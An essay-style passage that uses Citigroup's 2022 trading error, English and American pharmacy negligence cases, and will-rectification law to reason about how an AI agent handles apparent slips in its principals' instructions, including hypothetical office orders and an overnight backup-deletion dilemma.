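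### A basket worth $444 billion

Citigroup's London error of 2 May 2022 was also a mistake about quantity. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

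The trader checked the total, but the field showing it depended on an outside data feed that was down. The software used a price of −1 instead, so the field read −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

At 8.56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. One soft block would have warned that the whole basket was worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the value could not be found. A last window then showed a sale of about $196 billion for confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK".

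The table follows the orders through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders the trader could not release | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
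| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each company's shares separately. One stopped any order above $2 billion, and another stopped any order for more than 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. No hard block in London applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit at the time of the error, $4 billion, would have stopped all 349 orders.

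The selling program was supposed to spread its orders over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 9.10, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares had dropped by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the Covid pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the error. Monitoring staff received 284 alerts about large orders and did not pass them on. A different team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

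The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined it another £33,880,000 in its *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA (2024) reported that Citigroup did not dispute its findings.

The final window showed the correct figure and the trader still clicked "OK", which is the most worrying detail for anyone designing the questions an agent asks. People who have just dismissed 711 warnings are unlikely to read the next one carefully. A single question comparing the $196 billion with the desk's usual basket might have been more effective than all the warnings. The hard blocks and automatic suspensions did not depend on the trader's attention, and the hard blocks took effect before Citigroup had sold anything.

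### The price of certainty

Fixed percentages let both sides of a trade work out for themselves whether it is likely to stand, which matters because they may rely on it within seconds to buy or sell something else. A trader who regrets a purchase close to the market price also cannot cancel it by claiming he mistyped.

But the percentage thresholds don't depend on how much money is at stake. Suppose a share last sold for $100 and the threshold is 6%. A trader who mistakenly buys 100,000 shares at $105 has overpaid by $500,000 and has no remedy. Another who mistakenly buys ten shares at $107 has overpaid by $70 and can ask the exchange to cancel the trade. An agent considering a correction should compare the cost of correcting wrongly with the cost of wrongly leaving the instruction alone. Under that approach, the first trader would get more help than the second.

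Officials also cancel trades that one party meant to make. In the earlier example, the seller may have deliberately offered his shares at $46 in case a buyer was desperate. Under the law on snapping up, he could keep the sale unless he knew, or in America had reason to know, that the buyer had made a mistake, but exchange officials can cancel it even if he didn't know.

The rules are harder to abuse than a test of intent, but a dishonest trader can still sometimes exploit them. Suppose he buys at $46 because of a takeover rumour, and the company denies the rumour 20 minutes later. He could tell the exchange that he mistyped. The official may consider the news, but comparing $46 with $40 will not show that the trader is lying. The main protection is the 30-minute deadline, which gives him little time to find out whether he will regret the trade.

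Price bands have a different disadvantage, which is that they prevent deliberate trades. In the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges concede that the overnight bands may keep prices from reflecting new information. They expect this to affect only a minority of shares and think protection against mistaken trades is worth it. They also end the bands at 4 a.m., before the hours when companies often announce results.

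These trade-offs make more sense for shares than for most instructions. Blocking a share trade can make someone permanently miss an opportunity, but thousands of strangers need to know which trades are final. An office buying paper has one supplier and plenty of time, so it can use a numerical limit to determine when somebody must check an order, and let that person decide what to do.

### Setting limits on paper

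An office usually orders 10 boxes of paper a month at about $40 each. The manager could set these limits in her purchasing software before she lets an agent use it:

| Boxes ordered this month, including the new order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | The agent places the order and tells her |
| 21 to 60 | The agent asks her to confirm the number |
| Over 60 | The software refuses the order until she raises the limit |

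If she now types 100 instead of 10, the software refuses the order. The agent can tell her that 100 boxes would cost about $4,000 and that she usually buys 10. If she has a large mailing to print, she can raise the limit for this order. She is unlikely to make the same typing error in both the order and the limit. The higher limit should expire once the agent has placed the order, so that it doesn't stay in force for two years as Citigroup's 15% limit did.

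The limit counts boxes over a month because an agent could place ten orders of 10 boxes without exceeding a per-order limit, much as most of Citigroup's orders were too small to trigger the $2 billion block. If the software cannot read the month's total, it should refuse the order rather than treat the total as zero.

Small errors will get through the limits. If the manager types 20 instead of 10, the agent will order 20, and the office will have $400 of spare paper to use the following month. She could catch this by lowering the first limit to 10, but then she would have to answer a question whenever the office needed one extra box. She can make such errors cheaper by choosing a supplier that allows free cancellation until the end of the day. Nasdaq counts its 30 minutes from the trade because traders are watching their screens. A manager may be in a meeting, so she needs longer, and the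 agent should tell her as soon as it has placed the order.

The agent must not be able to change these limits or answer its own questions, because it has a task to finish. In London, the person who wanted the trade done could also dismiss the warnings. A second model would be a weak safeguard because it might find a large order plausible for the same reason the first did, whereas the software only has to compare 100 with 60.

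Numerical limits help less when the mistake is in a word. A manager could block the deletion of any backup less than 30 days old, which would stop her mistaken order to delete backups "newer than 30 days". But the block would also stop that order if those backups were infected and she meant what she wrote, and she would then have to lift it herself. Nor could the agent learn from the block whether she wanted the older backups deleted.

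The office and its supplier could go further and agree on their own version of the exchanges' rule. For example, they could let the office cancel any order more than five times its average over the past six months, as long as it does so by noon the next day, without giving a reason. They wouldn't have to argue about whether 100 was a slip. An office that meant to order 100 boxes and then found cheaper paper could also use the rule to back out, but the supplier can protect itself by not loading the van until noon.

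## The duty to query a prescription that looks wrong

Pharmacists can check a dose against a published range, much as an exchange official checks a price against a percentage. English judges also expect them to consider whether the doctor meant what he wrote. A pharmacist who doubts it has to ask the doctor, and may not fill the prescription regardless or rewrite it on his own authority. An AI agent with a doubtful order is in much the same position, except that a pharmacist's error usually harms the patient rather than the doctor who wrote the prescription.

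### Orders filled as written

In *Dwyer v Roderick* (1983), a patient developed gangrene and lost toes after an overdose of migraine tablets. Byrne (2012), in *The Pharmacist's Liability in the Tort of Negligence and Product Liability Law*, explains that the pharmacist followed the doctor's directions literally. He was still negligent because he had not queried such a high dose. He bore 40% of the liability and the doctor 60%.

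In *Prendergast v Sam & Dee Ltd* (1989), a doctor wrote "Amoxil", an antibiotic, so badly that the pharmacist misread it and supplied Daonil, a diabetes drug. The patient suffered permanent brain damage. The prescription made little sense for Daonil because the strength was 25 times the normal one, the frequency and quantity were odd, and the patient was also getting asthma medicine. Dillon LJ said that a pharmacist in doubt must contact the doctor.

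The doctor argued that the pharmacist's blunder was so glaring that his handwriting had not caused the injury. The judges disagreed, because a doctor should expect some pharmacists to be busy or tired. According to *Illegible prescriptions* (Magrath, 1988), this was apparently the first case of its kind in which the doctor was liable too. An agent's duty to ask likewise doesn't excuse its principal from writing clearly. When an order looks wrong in several ways, the agent may have misread it, so if it is working from a scan or voice recording, it should go back to the original before suggesting that the author made a mistake.

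Some prescribing errors are the same kind of mistake as errors in an office order. Chemist+Druggist's *With access to records comes greater responsibility* describes a doctor who meant to prescribe 10 mg of slow-release morphine but wrote 100 mg. The pharmacy's records showed no earlier prescription above 10 mg, but the pharmacist didn't check with anyone, and the patient died.

Pharmacists also skip the call because it is inconvenient. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigated a pharmacist who supplied the blood-pressure drug Trandate to a man who had been taking the painkiller tramadol. The man's wife said the hospital doctor would have left by then. The pharmacy was busy and she was in a hurry, so the pharmacist agreed to fill the prescription without questioning it.

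### A normal dose for someone else

A slip is harder to notice when the result looks normal. Cathy Horton, an American lawyer living in England, took 0.5 mg of the steroid dexamethasone a day for an adrenal condition. In July 2001 her doctor, who had prescribed the right tablets a month earlier, wrote 4 mg instead. *Horton v Evans & Anor* (2006), the High Court judgment, records that the pharmacist's screen listed seven earlier prescriptions, all for 0.5 mg. He noticed the difference, looked up the drug, found that the usual range was 0.5 to 10 mg a day, and dispensed the 4 mg tablets.

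Keith J held that this was negligent. Checking the range might have been enough for a new patient, but Horton's history raised the question of "whether the prescription really represented what Dr Evans had intended". The pharmacy's own manual required staff to query any change of strength with the patient or the prescriber.

The pharmacist could have phoned the doctor and still missed the error in the tablets' strength. The prescription did not say how many tablets to take. Keith J thought it wrong to assume one a day, since 28 tablets could also mean two a day for a fortnight or half a tablet a day for eight weeks. But if the pharmacist had asked only how many to take, the doctor would have said "one a day" and the pharmacist would probably have dispensed the wrong strength. The pharmacist needed to mention that the patient's earlier tablets had been an eighth as strong.

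Two expert witnesses disagreed about what the pharmacist should have done if he could reach neither the doctor nor Horton. One would have withheld the tablets. The other would have weighed the risk of supplying them against the risk of withholding them, and thought supplying them justified. Keith J preferred the first view. Horton had been on the lowest possible dose, so a few days without the drug would have been far less risky than a dose so many times higher.

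A second doctor then repeated the error. On a trip to the United States, Horton showed him the bottle and apparently told him that it held four weeks' supply. He worked out from the label that she took 4 mg a day and prescribed 4 mg tablets. By the end of October she was seriously ill, with paranoia and panic attacks. The judge did not blame the second doctor for relying on the label and held the pharmacy responsible for the harm. An agent can pass on an error in a similar way if it copies a doubtful figure into a report, where the next reader has no reason to question it.

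### What a pharmacist may change without a call

British pharmacies did not stock 4 mg tablets at the time, so Horton's pharmacist supplied about twice as many 2 mg tablets without calling the doctor. Keith J did not object to that substitution in itself. Byrne gives another example from Ireland's public health scheme, where a pharmacist may in exceptional circumstances dispense a month's medicine in smaller lots if the patient cannot manage it all safely, even if the doctor has not asked for this.

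Both changes leave the patient with the drug and daily dose that the doctor chose. Ordinarily, the prescriber decides whether to change the drug or the dose. By the same reasoning, an agent told to buy 10 boxes of paper may buy two cartons of five, but it should ask before buying a different grade.

Even when a substitution is harmless, the right person needs to be told about it. The judge thought the pharmacist had probably mentioned the weaker tablets to Horton's nanny when she collected them, and that the nanny had forgotten to pass the message on. Horton went on taking one a day, believing they were her usual 0.5 mg. If she had heard about the change, she would have discovered the doctor's slip.

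### When the doctor's office says "okay"

In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Horner v. Spalitto* (1999), the pharmacist did make a call. Franklin Horner brought in prescriptions for Placidyl, a strong hypnotic, and diazepam, which increases its effect. The pharmacist compared the Placidyl dose with his manual:

| Use | Single dose | Times a day | Most in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 500 or 750 mg | Once | 750 mg |
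| Sedation | 100 to 200 mg | Up to three | 600 mg |
| Horner's prescription | 750 mg | Three | 2,250 mg |

When the pharmacist phoned the doctor's office, someone there said it was "okay" because Horner had to be kept sedated all day. The pharmacist filled both prescriptions, and Horner was dead six days later.

The answer explained why Horner was to take the drug three times a day, but not why each dose was so large. The prescription combined the size of a sleeping dose with the frequency of a sedative one, which looks like a slip, though the court did not decide that point. The trial judge had dismissed the family's claim, reasoning that a pharmacist need only fill prescriptions accurately. The appeal court sent the case back because it did not know whether the pharmacist had told the doctor how far the dose exceeded the normal one, or that the diazepam would make its effects worse.

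Some other American courts have been less demanding. In 1989 the Supreme Court of Washington held that pharmacists had no duty to question a doctor's judgment about a prescription, because they do not know the patient's medical history and constant second-guessing would set the two professions against each other. Michigan judges also said that pharmacists should not have to second-guess every prescription, though Byrne considers it clear that any court would expect them to identify obvious errors. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania court went further, holding that everyone in a medical team must be "to a limited extent, his brother's keeper". The pharmacy bore 65% of the fault.

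Washington's reasons for leaving treatment decisions to doctors are good, but they are much weaker as reasons not to ask about a possible slip. A pharmacist who asks "Did you mean 4 mg?" isn't challenging the doctor's judgment, and he doesn't need the patient's full history to see that the dose has risen eightfold.

If the doctor hears exactly what is wrong and still confirms the dose, it is probably a treatment decision the pharmacist disagrees with rather than a slip. The Missouri court left open whether the pharmacist should have done more to warn both the doctor and Horner. Indiana's Supreme Court has held that when a patient collects a dangerous drug faster than the doctor prescribed it, the pharmacist must stop supplying it until the doctor gives direct and explicit instructions. A pharmacist who remains convinced that a dose could kill can decline to supply it, but he should not quietly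 hand over a smaller one. An AI agent can respond in the same way to a confirmed order that would seriously harm other people.

### Warnings that doctors click past

Hospital software now raises many of these questions automatically. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and allergies and may show a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings.

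Many overrides are correct. The review describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 warnings per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor there who dismissed every warning unread would have been right about 44 times out of 48, but would have missed about four significant warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false warnings make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the true ones. In a Michigan case that Byrne discusses, a pharmacy's computer detected a dangerous interaction, but a technician overrode the warning. The patient had a stroke and later killed himself.

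Warnings can still be useful when doctors override most of them. The same allergy study notes that such systems have been associated with reductions in medication errors of up to 81% in hospitals. Most of the benefit may come from the few warnings that doctors accept.

Doctors pay more attention when the software is more selective. The medical centre with 48 warnings per admission redesigned its system to give 75% fewer, and found that doctors accepted it better. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a study from Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode only 22% to 29% of warnings, perhaps because the most common ones concerned major interactions and single doses above the maximum.

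It also helps to check the patient's records for an answer before querying a prescription. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers riskier. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before and about 4% when there was no such record. They presumably thought that patients who had tolerated the drug could take it again. Software that took earlier use into account could interrupt doctors less often, although a patient who has tolerated a drug once is not certain to be safe.

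Other warnings reach someone who cannot act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's medicines that appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part.

### Language models that check prescriptions

Language models can check a prescription against the diagnosis as well as against fixed rules. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, at a Shanghai hospital. They gave the model the relevant text from each drug's package insert. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions, so that each prescription had one review with the model's help and one without. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of them inappropriate and the other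 151 sound.

| Reviewer | Errors missed, out of 62 | False alarms, out of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 28 | 9 |
| Model alone | 0 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with the model | 1 | 5 |

The pharmacists also worked about twice as fast with the model. Each of its warnings came with evidence from the package insert, and the pharmacists overrode only 14% of the warnings. But they accepted five of the 15 false alarms and dismissed one real error. The model's output contained false statements about 19.7% of the prescriptions when it lacked the package inserts and 4.7% when it had them.

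These are impressive results from a small model, but most of the errors were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and only 11 concerned the dose. The trial did not separate slips from poor choices. The model also had no access to the patient's earlier prescriptions. It would probably have passed Horton's 4 mg tablets, as her pharmacist did, because the dose was within the usual range.

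An earlier trial in Singapore had weaker results. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists 40 invented but realistic cases containing 91 errors. The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors on average when working alone and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, although the differences between the pharmacists, the model and the two together were not statistically significant. For inappropriate dosing, the pharmacists' score fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model. Ong and colleagues suggest that wrong advice from an AI can mislead the expert who receives it. An agent that proposes the wrong correction could likewise mislead a principal who trusts it.

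The Shanghai prescriptions contained many more errors than an agent's orders are likely to. Almost a third were inappropriate, so most of the model's warnings were real. Liu and colleagues point out that if errors were rarer, more of the warnings would be false. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 prescriptions if the model kept catching every error and wrongly flagged 9.9% of the sound ones:

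| Prescriptions with errors | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 290 | 71 | 80% |
| 10% | 100 | 89 | 53% |
| 5% | 50 | 94 | 35% |
| 1% | 10 | 98 | 9% |

An agent with the same error rates, handling orders of which 1% contained slips, would ask about ten needless questions for every useful one.

For the same reason, test questions are a poor guide to how often a model would interrupt people at work. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five models on 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition. Such a test can rank models, but errors may be more common in a question bank than in a day's ordinary prescriptions.

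### What an agent should ask and record

Suppose a manager tells her agent to pay an employee, Ms Shah, a £5,000 bonus when everyone else in the same grade is getting £500. The agent should first look for an explanation in the messages and files it already has. If it finds an email about persuading Ms Shah to turn down another job, it has no reason to interrupt the manager. If it finds nothing, the sum is large enough to justify a short question.

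A good question would be "You've put £5,000 for Ms Shah, but the other 11 people in her grade get £500. Is £5,000 right, or did you mean £500?" The manager can answer in one word because the question includes the doubtful figure, the reason for the doubt and the likely correction. If the agent wrote only "Please confirm the bonus payments", she could approve the whole list without noticing the extra zero. Horner's pharmacist may have received the same kind of approval. If the agent also has small doubts about the spelling of two names, it can list them at the end of the job instead of interrupting her for each one.

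The agent should ask the manager, since she chose the figure. If her assistant replies that it is "okay", the agent should find out whether he asked her.

The agent should then record the question, the answer and who gave it. In Horton's case, the pharmacy suggested that one of its staff might have checked the prescription with the doctor. Keith J rejected this partly because the prescriptions book contained no note of a query. Pharmacy Times' *The Dosage Was Too High, No Matter Where the Rx Was Filled* (2002) describes a North Carolina pharmacist who dispensed four times the intended daily dose of a steroid. She testified that she had phoned the clinic, where a woman put her on hold and then confirmed the dose. A note made during such a call, naming the person who answered, is better evidence than a later memory.

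A record also saves the manager from answering the same question twice. If she replies that £5,000 is right because Ms Shah has agreed to stay for two years, the agent can attach that reason to the payment so that the company's accountant doesn't have to ask her again. But the answer covers only this bonus. If she enters £5,000 for Ms Shah again next year, the agent should ask again, because she may have copied the old figure by mistake.

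## Instructions from someone who can no longer be asked

A pharmacist who suspects an error in a prescription can telephone the doctor, but a judge who suspects a slip in a will cannot ask its author, the testator, what she meant, because a will takes effect only after she has died. English and American courts long responded by refusing to reform wills at all. According to Shannon's *Rewarding the negligent and punishing the diligent*, wills were the only documents that English courts could not rectify before 1982, however strong the evidence.

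### Why courts refused

When someone claims that a will contains a mistake, the testator can no longer confirm or deny it. The evidence is often a remark she supposedly made, reported by a witness who may stand to inherit. The will itself is her main protection against lies and faulty memories.

The formalities for making a will also protect the testator. An English will must be in writing, and she must sign it or acknowledge her signature in front of two witnesses, who also sign. These steps provide proof of what she wanted, make her aware that the decision is serious and make it harder to deceive her. If a judge later adds a missing gift, nobody has witnessed the new words.

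*Reformation of Wills on the Ground of Mistake* (Langbein and Waggoner, 1982) argued that judges worried more about adding unwitnessed words to a will than about relying on unreliable outside evidence. Judges often accepted such evidence if they could call the result interpretation. In a California case from 1976, a woman had told her lawyer that if her sister died first, the sister's children should inherit. The lawyer wrote "my heirs", which also included relatives of the woman's late husband. The court declared the phrase ambiguous and excluded the husband's relatives. Langbein and Waggoner thought the will was perfectly clear and said the court had preferred the outside evidence to the will's words.

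They wanted courts to do this openly. Judges already reformed trusts and life insurance policies after the donor's death if the evidence was clear and convincing, even though a dead donor can no more reply than a dead testator. A living donor isn't always reliable either, since he may have changed his mind and now misremember what he first intended. A signed and witnessed will with one wrong term satisfies every purpose of the formalities except the need for proof, which a high standard of proof can meet.

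### New powers to correct a will

Parliament changed English law the same year with section 20 of the *Administration of Justice Act 1982*, which lets a court rectify a will that fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of a clerical error or a failure to understand her instructions. Claimants normally have six months to apply after someone is officially authorised to deal with the estate. Executors who distribute property after that are not liable for ignoring the possibility of a late claim, though the claimant may still be able to recover the property from whoever received it.

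The section does not cover a drafter who understood his instructions and chose his words deliberately, but misunderstood what they meant. Suppose a client wants to leave her niece a cottage and its furniture. A court can restore the cottage if the solicitor left it out by accident, but not if he wrote "all my chattels at the cottage" in the mistaken belief that "chattels" includes the building. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) criticises this distinction because the outcome depends on the drafter's state of mind rather than the testator's. It recommends extending the court's power to cover cases where drafters misunderstand their own words. In November 2026 the government had still not formally responded (Rose, 2026, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*).

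Two influential American texts go further. Section 12.1 of the Restatement (Third) of Property, published in final form in 2003, allows a court to reform even an unambiguous will. Section 2-805 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for the states, has done the same since 2008. Both require clear and convincing evidence of the mistake and of what the testator intended. Five states had adopted the Code's rule by 2015. Minnesota followed in 2016 (Minnesota Statutes, *Reformation To Correct Mistakes*, 2023) and Montana in 2019 (Montana Code Annotated, *Reformation to correct mistakes*, 2023).

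Both texts also cover mistakes "in expression or inducement". A mistake in inducement is a false belief that led the testator to write what she did, such as that her son was dead. Her will then records what she decided, so it contains no slip. The merchants who ordered horsebeans got no help when they acted on a similar false belief, but living people can learn the truth and make a new decision. An agent has little reason to correct mistakes of this kind, because someone in the organisation can usually make the new decision.

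### Two wills in the wrong hands

Alfred and Maureen Rawlings wanted to leave everything to each other and then to Terry Marley, who was unrelated but like a son to them. The UK Supreme Court's *Marley v Rawlings and another* (2014) recounts how their solicitor visited them on 17 May 1999 with two matching wills and gave each of them the other's by mistake. They signed, the solicitor and his secretary witnessed the signatures, and nobody noticed the error then or when Maureen died in 2003. Alfred died in 2006, leaving about £70,000 and a signed will that was written in Maureen's name and gave everything to Alfred himself.

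The couple's two sons would inherit if the will was invalid. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal ruled for them, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Alfred had signed the document before two witnesses and intended it to be his will, which satisfied the formalities. The court then replaced the typed text with the text that Maureen had signed.

The sons' lawyers argued that handing someone the wrong document was not a "clerical error". According to CMS's *Solicitors' PI*, Lord Neuberger thought such a narrow meaning would be "capricious or arbitrary" and applied the phrase to mistakes in routine office work.

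The judges could take the right words from a document written the same day, before anyone had a reason to argue about them, so they did not have to compose any themselves. An AI agent can come across a similar swap. Suppose a manager writes one order for a test server and another for a live server, then pastes each into the wrong job. An agent that can read both jobs can be almost certain what happened, but if it can read only its own, it knows that something is wrong without knowing what the correct order is.

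Even this obvious mistake took three courts to correct. In *Marley (Appellant) v Rawlings and another (Respondents) (Costs)* (2014), the UK Supreme Court made the solicitor's insurers pay most of the legal costs. If the costs had come out of the small estate, Marley would have gained nothing by winning.

### A will that covered two deaths out of three

The California Supreme Court decided a harder case in *Estate of Duke* (2015). In 1984 Irving Duke, aged 72, wrote his will by hand. He left one dollar to his brother and the rest of his estate to his wife Beatrice, who was 58. If the couple died "at the same moment", two charities, the City of Hope and the Jewish National Fund, would share the estate in memory of his sister and parents. He disinherited everyone else. Beatrice died in 2002 and Irving in 2007.

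| Who died first | What the will provided |
|---|---|
| Irving | Almost everything to Beatrice |
| Neither, because they died together | Half to each charity |
| Beatrice | No gift of the estate |

Irving's two nephews claimed the estate as his closest relatives. The lower courts ruled for them because a 1965 precedent barred outside evidence when a will was unambiguous. The appeal judges ruled reluctantly, finding it "difficult to imagine" that Irving wanted the charities to benefit only if he and Beatrice died together. Nonprofit Issues reports that after Beatrice's death, Irving gave the City of Hope substantial amounts and told its representative that he was leaving his estate to the two charities.

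The California Supreme Court abandoned the 1965 rule. It held that a judge may reform an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence shows both that the testator made a mistake in expressing his intention and what specific gifts he intended when he wrote the will. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider the evidence.

Whether Irving's will contained a slip depends on what he had in mind in 1984. If he meant the charities to inherit whenever Beatrice could not, "at the same moment" was a slip, because the phrase covered less than he meant. But he may never have considered that a wife 14 years younger might die first. In that case his words expressed everything he had decided, and the will had a gap. The court accepted that his only mistake would then be failing to change the will after she died, which reformation could not correct.

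His remark to the City of Hope suggests that he thought the will already covered her death, but he made it about two decades after writing the will and may have forgotten the wording. His gifts show what he wanted after 2002 but little about what he wanted in 1984. He also left the will unchanged for five years, without even naming an executor to replace Beatrice. He may have believed the will was in order, or he may never have got round to changing it. On this evidence, a gap in his plans seems at least as likely as a slip in the wording, and the charities needed evidence from closer to 1984, such as a letter.

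The court's rule also does not cover a testator who leaves someone a sum that he expects to support her for life but that turns out to be too small. The will states the gift he chose, so a judge would have to decide what he would have given if he had known. The court left open whether a judge may ever do that. In New Jersey, judges may already carry out what a testator "probably intended" for a situation he did not foresee.

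Agents routinely have to fill gaps like this. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a business tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user then writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and not thought about French speakers, or it may have wanted English regardless of the user's language. If nothing else settles which it meant, Claude might answer formally in both languages, which takes little extra effort and satisfies either intention. A judge could not do the same with Irving's estate, because the charities and the nephews could not both receive all of it.

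### The worry about false claims

The nephews in *Duke* argued that a contract has only a few parties, whereas anyone can claim that a dead man meant to leave him something. *Warning of clerical error "floodgates"* (New Law Journal, 2014) reports similar fears among English solicitors after *Marley*. The California court replied that few people will have both a connection with the testator and clear and convincing evidence of the mistake and the intended gifts. Courts also accept outside evidence to prove what a lost will contained, and such evidence is no more reliable in those cases.

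This is a good answer to baseless claims but a weaker one to plausible claims, because a witness who honestly misremembers a conversation can be very convincing. The City of Hope's representative also spoke for an organisation that stood to gain. A record from before the dispute deserves more weight, since its author had less reason to slant it.

*My Will Be Done*, an article on unusual testators, raises a different objection, which is that letting courts correct wills puts strange gifts at risk. Under the old rule, someone could make a strange gift knowing that the courts would follow her words. Now a disappointed relative can argue that the gift was a mistake, and the stranger the gift is, the easier a judge may find that to believe. The high standard of proof reduces this risk but does not remove it. Language models have a similar bias towards the usual term. A testator can reduce the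 risk further by writing down her reason, and so can a manager who leaves an odd order before going on holiday.

### When an agent has nobody to ask

A judge who refuses to reform a will is still deciding who gets the property, because the estate has to go to someone. An AI agent can often leave a job undone without deciding anything. If it is unsure whether to delete a set of files and keeps them, the manager can still delete them later.

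Developers nonetheless expect agents to work unattended. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that handles complex projects "all while you focus on other priorities". Anthropic's constitution counts unnecessary questions about simple tasks as a fault, but it also instructs Claude to avoid severe or irreversible harm even when someone asks for it. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent. An agent working overnight can use that test to do everything that would be the same on any plausible reading of the order and leave the rest until morning.

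Suppose an accountant told an agent to delete payment records after "6 months" and then left the company. The first records are now due for deletion, and the agent finds a note from the company's tax adviser saying to keep them for six years. The accountant's successor may not know what he meant, but she doesn't need to. The records belong to the company, and she has authority to set a new period, so the agent should ask her how long to keep them rather than what he meant. A will is different because nobody inherits the testator's power to change it.

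The closest parallel to a will is an instruction from a user who has since died. Suppose a user scheduled his AI agent to delete most of his photographs on 1 December, and in November his sister writes to say that he has died. A human agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies. By analogy, the AI agent should suspend the deletion and find out who is handling the estate. It should not give the photographs to the sister merely because she says he promised them to her.

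His conversations with the agent may matter too. The Law Commission recommends letting courts treat electronic documents and recordings as a will if they show a person's clear and settled wishes. If he once told the agent who should have his savings, the agent should preserve the exact exchange for the executor and a court, but should not transfer any money itself.

### The backups at 3 a.m.

Suppose the manager writes "delete all backups newer than 30 days" at 6 p.m., asks the agent to do it overnight and boards a flight that lands at 8 a.m. The agent gets to the instruction at 3 a.m. The next backup starts at 4 a.m., and the disks are too full to hold it.

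The agent should first look for records from before it noticed the problem. It finds a message from the manager that afternoon complaining that expired backups were filling the disks, and no report of malicious software. It is now 95% sure that she meant "older". If wrongly deleting the old backups would cost $20,000, as before, acting on that belief has an expected loss of $1,000.

Waiting until 8 means missing the 4 a.m. backup. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company will need that backup, and not having it would cost $50,000, the expected loss from waiting is $50. The agent should therefore wait, even though it is probably right about the slip.

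A reversible step may be better still. If the company has a spare disk that the agent may use, it can move the oldest backups there and let the 4 a.m. backup run. If it needs permission, it can call the engineer on duty, who may be able to lend it the space and confirm that there has been no infection. But if he says "She obviously meant older, just delete them", the agent should check whether he is in charge of backups. If he is, he can give it a new order, which the agent should record as his decision. Otherwise, it should wait for her.

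The choice is harder if there is no spare disk, nobody answers, and the full disks will stop the company's sales system at 5 a.m., losing $30,000 before the manager lands. Waiting would then cost far more than the $1,000 expected loss from deleting the old backups. The agent should still look for a smaller step, such as pausing whatever is filling the disks or clearing temporary files that it can recreate. If that fails, it has a strong case for deleting only the oldest backup, provided that frees enough space to last until 8. The company could avoid leaving this decision to the agent by listing in advance which files it may delete in an emergency.

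The agent should leave the manager a short message to read when she lands. If the agent has deleted anything, the first line should say so. Otherwise the message should begin with the question she needs to answer, then explain what the agent moved and how to undo the move. It should also quote her order exactly as she typed it, because after a night on a plane she may remember writing "older".
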